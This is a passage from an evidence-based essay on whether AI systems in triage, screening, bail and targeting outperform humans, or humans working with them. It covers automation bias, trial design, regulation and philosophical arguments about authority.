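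The trials would have to be large. If soldiers fired unlawfully in one encounter in 1,000 and the machine halved that rate, showing the difference would take about 47,000 encounters each for the soldiers and the machine, by the same calculation as for other rare errors. A smaller study could concentrate on the hardest encounters, where violations are more common, but it would not show how often such encounters occur.

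Even a lawful attack can kill civilians, because the laws of war allow expected harm to bystanders that is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments can set stricter limits of their own, or relax them. A machine that applied the 2017 rules for Somalia without error would still have struck people whom the previous rules protected.

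## Does a person working with the machine do better than either alone?

Developers usually introduce these systems as advisers. A judge, nurse or analyst still makes the decision, and institutions count on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. Many studies test only whether the advice improves that person's decisions. But someone using the machine can do better than they would alone and still do worse than the machine alone. In that case, the person's review causes more errors than it prevents.

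### Over 100 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, machines alone and the two together. It converted 370 results into standard deviations to compare different tasks. On average, people with machines scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a machine did better than about 74% of unaided people. But people with machines scored 0.23 standard deviations below either people alone or machines alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

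The result depended heavily on whether people or the machine did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the machine did better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the two together 90%. In experiments with the same design on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the two together 69%.

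Combining people and machines also worked better for creating things, such as texts or images, than for choosing between fixed options. Creative tasks showed an average gain of 0.19, although this came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Decisions, the category that triage, bail and targeting fall into, showed a loss of 0.27.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI. The researchers used AI agents to find studies and extract their results, and by October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern matches that of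 the earlier experiments, and almost all the studies are new. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain that.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, object that such experiments rarely let people learn when to trust the machine. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 review, a typical experiment had about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

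When participants got both feedback and an explanation of the machine's answer, the combination of person and machine tended to beat the better of the two by 0.30. With explanations alone, it fell short by 0.31. The gain is uncertain, and no experiment had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. If Berger and colleagues are right, combinations could do better than the average results in jobs where people soon learn the outcome. This does not apply to bail, where selective labels hide many of the outcomes.

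### Doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about five written cases. The questions concerned what to do for a patient, such as how to follow up a lung nodule found by chance. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 and their normal reference works, and the other half could use only the reference works. The median score was 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, according to Brodeur and colleagues.

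Doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, but not measurably better than GPT-4 alone. The second comparison is imprecise because only 25 of the 400 graded answers came from GPT-4 alone. The true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in GPT-4's favour to 7 points in favour of doctors using it.

In the earlier trial on diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. The scoring may explain why they did about as well as GPT-4 alone this time. Graders gave credit for every reasonable point and took nothing off for wrong ones, so a doctor could add GPT-4's suggestions to their own without choosing between them. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers alone might have raised the scores. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

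The later model o1-preview scored 86% on the same five cases, although different doctors graded its answers. Brodeur and colleagues did not test doctors working with o1-preview, so their results don't show how close doctors using it would come to that score.

### When the machine is wrong

An average can hide what happens when the machine is wrong, which is when human review matters most. Researchers at Ohio State University tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated their concern about ten intensive care patients, with or without an AI prediction of whether each patient would need emergency care.

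*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages are changes in how well participants separated emergencies from other patients. A 100% loss means they no longer separated them at all, and a larger loss means they tended to worry more about the wrong patients.

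The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so the nurses could in principle have corrected it. Instead, they often followed its misleading predictions. Some participants also saw notes pointing out relevant data, but Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that these notes had very little influence, even when they did not support the prediction.

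Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on it. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Real systems make far fewer errors, and these readings had no consequences for patients, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

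A machine can also make people's judgments worse when it fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% with a system that had failed to flag those cancers, a loss of 32 percentage points. If the system's flags raised detection by 8 points for the cancers it did catch, it would have to miss fewer than one cancer in five to raise detection overall (8 / (8 + 32) = 1/5).

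Training may not prevent these errors. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate mistakes still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

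### Telling good advice from bad

A calculation shows what a person has to do to improve on a machine. Suppose a person and a machine separately judge 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The person is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 560 cases and both are wrong in 60. Only the machine is right in 240, and only the person in 140.

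The person keeps any answer on which the two agree, so the result depends on the 380 disagreements. If the person accepts the machine's answer in half of these at random, they get 560 + 120 + 70 = 750 correct answers. Accepting more or less of the advice at random moves the total between 700 and 800. The person beats the machine's 800 only if most of their rejections are correct. The same condition applies to experts who override a formula.

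| How the decision is made | Correct answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 700 |
| Machine alone | 800 |
| Person accepts half of the conflicting advice at random | 750 |
| Person accepts 90% of the correct conflicting advice and 50% of the wrong | 846 |
| Person and machine answer separately, and a second person settles disagreements | 826 |

People often misjudge when to accept AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied ten datasets in which people had judged cases with and without AI advice. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person accepted its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and rejected it 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, these averages imply that it was wrong in only about 43% of the cases where people rejected its answer. Accepting the advice every time would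 have produced about 35 more correct answers per 1,000 cases.

These people trusted the machine too little, while the radiologists and nurses trusted it too much. The timing of the advice may explain part of the difference. In several of the ten datasets, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and may have been reluctant to change it. The radiologists saw the machine's suggestion from the start, after ten correct suggestions had taught them to trust it. In both situations, people could not tell reliably enough when the machine was wrong. Judges in Dane County may have had the same difficulty, since seeing risk scores did not make them noticeably more accurate.

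### Judging separately and then combining

Berger and colleagues propose a way to combine human and AI judgments without asking people to evaluate advice. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The ten datasets contained more than 41,000 human judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopy images, rearrest, fake videos and other subjects. In all ten, the separate method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points. When the AI also explained its answers, the separate method still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely identify better than chance, so they could add little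 as tiebreakers.

The method does not always beat the machine alone either. At the accuracies from the earlier hotel-review experiment, 55% for people and 73% for the machine, it would be right only about 66% of the time if their errors were unrelated. It works best when people and machines are both fairly accurate and make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* gives the same reason for the success of combining human and AI diagnoses in a study of more than 2,100 written cases.

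However, when the AI was wrong, the separate method was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with AI advice. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI, whereas people who had already chosen the right answer usually kept it. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital that cares most about avoiding a few catastrophic machine errors might therefore prefer an arrangement that is less accurate overall.

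The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A fairer test would give the same extra help to people receiving AI advice, for instance by letting them consult a colleague. The researchers recombined answers from earlier experiments, so a test in a working clinic or court could give different results.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for combining people and machines comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram in standard screening. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

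The trial of AI-supported mammography screening randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and Sánchez gives the earlier results on detection and workload.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
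| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do in the AI group than in the other group. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. They tend to be aggressive, so their number is a good check on whether a programme misses dangerous disease. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other.

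The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept AI screening if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result passed but does not prove that AI reduces them.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undiagnosed for at least two years. Earlier treatment may save some of those women's lives, but some of the cancers might never have harmed anyone. Finding harmless cancers would raise the detection rate and the measured sensitivity. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

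*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar gain outside the trial. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it.

MASAI had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The confidence intervals overlap, so the radiologist's contribution is uncertain.

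ScreenTrustCAD also tested a method in which radiologists and the AI judged each mammogram separately. Two radiologists read it without seeing the AI's result, and any case with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional screening.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps in tasks like these because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis, however, takes almost as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. MASAI also changed how the radiologists divided their time, so its benefits did not depend only on how well they judged the software's advice.

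### Skills that fade

Even when working with a machine improves results, it may weaken people's own skills. Software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy helps doctors find more adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of those examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it.

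A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI.

The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone, but the patients may have differed. For example, if doctors tended to use the software for higher-risk patients, those examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The study can't show whether any loss of skill lasts. Automation also left Patriot crews with little practice at identifying targets.

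If people do lose skill, the human baseline falls after adoption. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before a hospital introduces AI and 34% with it, a gain of 6 points. A year later, they still find adenomas in 34% of patients with AI, but in only 22% without it. A new comparison would show a gain of 12 points, although patients are no better off than a year earlier. If the software then failed, doctors would find adenomas in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the hospital introduced it.

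## What should be shown before a machine is given authority to decide?

People often miss a machine's mistakes, so requiring someone to approve its output isn't enough to make it safe. Before an institution hands over any authority, it needs evidence about how the machine performs, both alone and with its users. Existing rules for hospitals, armies and courts require some of this evidence, but none of the main ones includes a general requirement to compare the machine with a human baseline.

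| Rules | Main demand | Human baseline required? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Safety and effectiveness, usually shown by similarity to a device already on sale | Not in general, though the regulator often expects one for software that helps doctors read scans |
| TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI | Full reporting of medical studies | No |
| US weapons directive 3000.09 | Realistic testing and senior approval | No |
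| EU AI Act | Suitable accuracy and human oversight in high-risk uses | No |

### Rules for medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices once the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If nobody compared the older product with doctors, the new one can reach hospitals without that comparison too. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA often expects a study in which doctors read the same images with and without the software.

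In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects eye damage caused by diabetes and was the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, its sensitivity was 87%, against a target of at least 85%, and its false-alarm rate was 9%, against a target of at most 17.5%. A specialist reading centre supplied the reference standard, but the trial didn't measure how well doctors would have done on the same patients. Meeting fixed targets doesn't show that the machine is as good as an eye specialist, but such targets are reasonable if the alternative is no eye examination at all, as it is for many people with diabetes.

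In 2016 Congress exempted from FDA review certain programs that advise clinicians, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This exemption relies on clinicians to catch errors.

Many journals also ask researchers to follow reporting standards. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items to report in studies that develop or test prediction models. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the reporting of small, early studies with real patients, including how staff used the system and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials, including the software version and how its output contributed to decisions.

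These standards make weak evidence easier to recognise, but they don't set a minimum level of performance. A trial could follow every item in CONSORT-AI and still report that the machine harmed patients. Better reporting would still help. Ashour and El-Banna found that studies of AI triage often left out calibration and performance at particular thresholds.

### Rules for weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. Developers must test them in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. The armed forces must also train operators, provide a way to deactivate the system, and monitor it for changes that require new tests.

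The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but doesn't define "acceptable" or mention how often human crews make the same mistakes.

Supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior reviews. This exemption appears to cover Patriot's use against missiles. Software such as Maven does not need the reviews either, as long as a person selects each target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should explicitly include software that can direct an attack without a human operator. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic testing, and the waiver for urgent military need removes only the senior reviews.

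In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline for the update passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public.

A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such a repository could show how often crews stopped the Patriot system from firing on a friendly aircraft, a figure missing from the existing record.

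The Pentagon now has less capacity to check its own tests. The directive relies on an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether the weapons it oversees have met the testing standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save over $300 million a year.

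Congress's auditors at the GAO later found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The other programmes must still test their weapons, but the office does not independently check their results.

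### Rules for courts and other high-risk uses

The EU AI Act treats several of the uses discussed here as high-risk, including emergency triage, some police assessments of who will reoffend, and tools that help judges interpret facts and law. Developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act does not apply to military systems.

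A developer could meet the accuracy duty by declaring an AUC of 0.70, even if the judges who will use the tool rank defendants better. The oversight duty is also mainly about design. It requires that a person be able to override the machine, but it doesn't require a trial showing that people do so when they should.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The United States has no national equivalent for court risk scores.

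### A staged standard

A stricter standard would require testing in stages, starting with the cheapest and safest tests. Suppose a group of ten emergency departments wants a program to set each patient's triage level, and nurses could veto its choices.

| Stage | What the hospital group would do |
|---|---|
| Written claim | State that version 3 of the program, used for adults with a nurse's veto, under-triages at most 2 percentage points more critically ill patients than nurses do now, without more over-triage |
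| Fair baseline | Measure nurses at work on day and night shifts, with their usual tools and the patient in front of them |
| External validation | Score the program on the group's own past records, using only what staff knew when each patient arrived |
| Silent trial | Run the program on every arrival for several weeks and withhold its output |
| Controlled trial | Compare care with and without the program, giving nurses only the veto they would have afterwards |
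| Limited conditions of use | Allow the program to decide only for the kinds of patient and equipment on which it passed |
| Monitoring | Check a random sample of patients every month, including some whom the program rated as mild |
| Withdrawal | Choose in advance the error rate at which the program loses its authority, and practise working without it |

Failure at any stage can end the process. The model for swollen kidneys in infants would have failed at the silent trial, before it affected any child. The evidence should also limit where a program is used. Ashour and El-Banna found only two studies of AI triage in children that they could summarise, so nurses, rather than a program tested on adults, should triage children.

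Passing the trial would justify only the authority that the trial tested. If the group later wanted to remove the nurses' veto, it would need a new trial.

### The size of the trial

Suppose that nurses under-triage 10% of critically ill patients. The group sets a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points, so the program fails unless the trial can rule out a rate 2 points or more above the nurses' rate. The group uses a one-sided 5% test, which gives a program exactly 2 points worse a 5% chance of passing. It also wants 80% power, meaning that a program exactly as good as the nurses would pass four times out of five. The number of critically ill patients needed in each arm of the trial is:

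n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 2,800

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power. If 2% of arrivals are critically ill, each arm needs about 140,000 arrivals, or 280,000 in total.

Since all patients share the same doctors, the group should assign whole weeks in each department to the program or to the nurses. Patients in the same department and week tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds a little less information. With 200 arrivals a day, a department sees about 28 critically ill patients a week. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.01, the trial must be about 1 + 27 × 0.01 = 1.27 times as large. The ten departments would see the required 355,000 or so arrivals in six months.

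With 2,800 critically ill patients in each arm, and leaving out the small correction for shared weeks, three possible results would be:

| Under-triage by nurses | Under-triage with the program | Upper limit of the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 1.8 points worse | Passes |
| 10% | 11% | 2.3 points worse | Fails |
| 10% | 8% | 0.7 points better | Passes, and does better than the nurses |

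A trial of a very good program can be much smaller. If the program's true rate were 8%, about 630 critically ill patients per arm would be enough to show non-inferiority. Halving the non-inferiority margin to 1 point, however, would require four times as many patients.

Choosing the margin also means deciding how much harm to accept. These departments would see about 14,600 critically ill patients a year, so a 2-point margin would allow up to 290 more of them to wait too long. The group would need a good reason to accept that risk, such as shorter waits for everyone else or more nurses free to treat patients. It should also set a limit on over-triage, because a program could avoid all under-triage by rating everyone as urgent.

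Careless trials make non-inferiority easier to show. If nurses vetoed most of the program's choices and used their own judgment, the two arms would have nearly the same results, and the program would pass despite making few of the decisions. The researchers should report how often nurses used the veto and what would have happened without it.

After adoption, the ten departments together would see about 1,200 critically ill patients a month. They would under-triage about 120 of them at a 10% error rate and about 144 at 12%. Suppose the group suspends the program in any month with 141 or more errors. If the rate is still 10%, it would suspend the program needlessly about one month in 40. If the rate has risen to 12%, it would have about a 60% chance of detecting the rise each month, so it would probably notice within two months. A single department would expect only 12 errors a month and could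 not tell a rise to 14 from chance, so the departments need to pool their results.

### Where no such trial is possible

An army can carry out most of the stages even though it can't randomly assign enemy attacks or repeat a war. It can write down its claim, measure how well its own analysts identify targets, and replay recorded video or radar tracks to people and machines. It can also run the software during real operations without showing the output to decision-makers, then have investigators with independent sources check a random sample of the targets that the software and the analysts each proposed, including those nobody struck.

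Some randomisation is possible even in war. Armed forces usually introduce new software to one unit after another. If they chose the order at random, the units still waiting would serve as a comparison group with little extra effort. CSIS recommends using military exercises to gain experience with autonomous systems before the next conflict, and exercises can be randomised freely.

If these methods leave serious doubt and a person has time to decide, the machine should only advise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. Such a law would need to require more than a person's signature. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure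 control.

Weaker evidence can justify automatic fire against a salvo of ballistic missiles, because a crew that has to approve every shot may stop so few that the result is close to no defence at all. But commanders should grant that authority only while it is needed and, as far as possible, only in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, which was not the case over Iraq in 2003.

### Objections to waiting

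If the machine is better than people, some patients it would have saved will die during testing. Suppose a good triage program would save 40 lives a year across the ten departments and a bad one would cause 40 more deaths a year. In a six-month trial, half the patients go without the program. If the program is good, 10 more people die than if it had been adopted at once. If it is bad, the trial also causes 10 deaths, but adopting the program without a trial and keeping it for ten years would cause 400.

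The trial therefore risks 10 lives to avoid losing 390. Assuming the trial gives the right answer, the group should skip it only if they are at least 97.5% sure that the program is good. If staff would notice a bad program within two years anyway, the trial would save only 70 lives, and that threshold falls to 87.5%. Machines have often done worse in use than in tests, so few developers can justify that much confidence from old records alone.

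The case for speed is stronger when the alternative is very poor, as in a clinic with no doctor. But the need for speed is also a reason to run trials faster. The British RECOVERY trial, for example, enrolled its first Covid-19 patient in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients.

In war, delay can leave an enemy with better weapons. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from autonomous systems it already uses in Ukraine. CSIS also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, so it is unclear how large Russia's lead is. The CSIS proposal to experiment in military exercises would fit a staged standard if the armed forces recorded failures as carefully as successes.

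A second objection is that human decision-makers never passed such tests. Judges don't have to show a low error rate before setting bail, and most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than a risk score. This is a good reason to measure people too, and to stop treating current practice as safe by default. A machine can meet the staged standard without being perfect, because a non-inferiority trial only tests whether it is nearly as good as the human decision-makers.

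There are also reasons to ask for more evidence about a machine than about one new nurse. A nurse who passes an exam probably has many abilities the exam didn't cover, such as noticing that a patient has turned grey, but a language model with the same mark may lack them. Chatbots that did well on medical questions still failed to help members of the public. A fault in a program can also affect more patients than one nurse's bad habit, because it can occur in every hospital that uses the program.

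Thirdly, models change faster than trials finish. MASAI began recruiting women in 2021 and published its final results in 2026. A developer may replace a language model several times before a trial of it ends. Requiring a full trial of every version would keep hospitals on old software, but treating every update as the same product would mean relying on a trial of different software.

A silent comparison can settle many of these cases. If the old and new versions give different triage levels to only 1% of critically ill patients, their under-triage rates can't differ by more than 1 percentage point, whichever version is right. The hospital can then focus on the patients whose triage levels differ. Similarly, the FDA can approve a developer's plan for future changes in advance, including how the developer will test them.

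Hospitals should still compare each new version of the program with the original human baseline. If a hospital allowed every version to be 2 percentage points worse than the last, under-triage could rise from 10% to 20% after five updates, even though each update had passed its test. Hospitals can also have nurses triage a small, randomly chosen group of patients without the program, which would reveal this kind of decline and give the nurses regular practice.

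### Why accuracy may not settle authority

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to letting a machine decide even if it passed every test. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them, and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon may know which operation is best for a patient and still need the patient's consent.

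Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives accuracy a larger role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. He makes an exception when deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The theory suits triage, because patients generally have reason to want the sickest treated first. It is harder to apply to sentencing, where people disagree about what punishment is for.

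Responsibility is a separate concern. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the main question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. If it exposes civilians to less danger than soldiers would, they see no injustice in using it under proper regulation.

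American policy avoids Sparrow's gap by assigning responsibility in advance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the June 2026 memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with an outside regulator. This guarantees that someone will answer for a mistake, even if that person could not have prevented it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado came close to that position.

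People subject to a decision may also be owed reasons and a chance to challenge it. In 2013 a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his COMPAS score. Loomis could check the facts that went into the score but not how much each one counted, because the company kept its method secret. He appealed on that ground, among others. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, but ruled that a score can't determine a sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about its limits.

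In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to judgment themselves. However accurate a machine was, it could not one day be a defendant, as a human judge could. If they are right, no test result could justify fully automated sentencing.

Aziz Huq disagrees in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He finds the usual arguments for such a right weak, and would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A judge may also sincerely give reasons that did not drive the ruling. Researchers can change a defendant's race in a program's input and see whether the output changes, but they can't repeat a judge's decision this way. In medicine, Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy often matters more than explanation, because doctors have long prescribed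 effective drugs without knowing how they work.

The strength of these arguments depends on the setting. A patient whom a program rates too low can complain to a nurse, who can reassess them within minutes, so a hospital can offer a quick appeal without giving up much of the program's accuracy. A defendant needs a reason specific enough to dispute and a judge with the time and authority to overrule the score. Courts can also test this safeguard, for instance by putting known errors into practice cases and counting how many an appeal corrects. A person killed by mistake in an air strike can't appeal, so any challenge to the target has to come from someone else before the weapon is fired.
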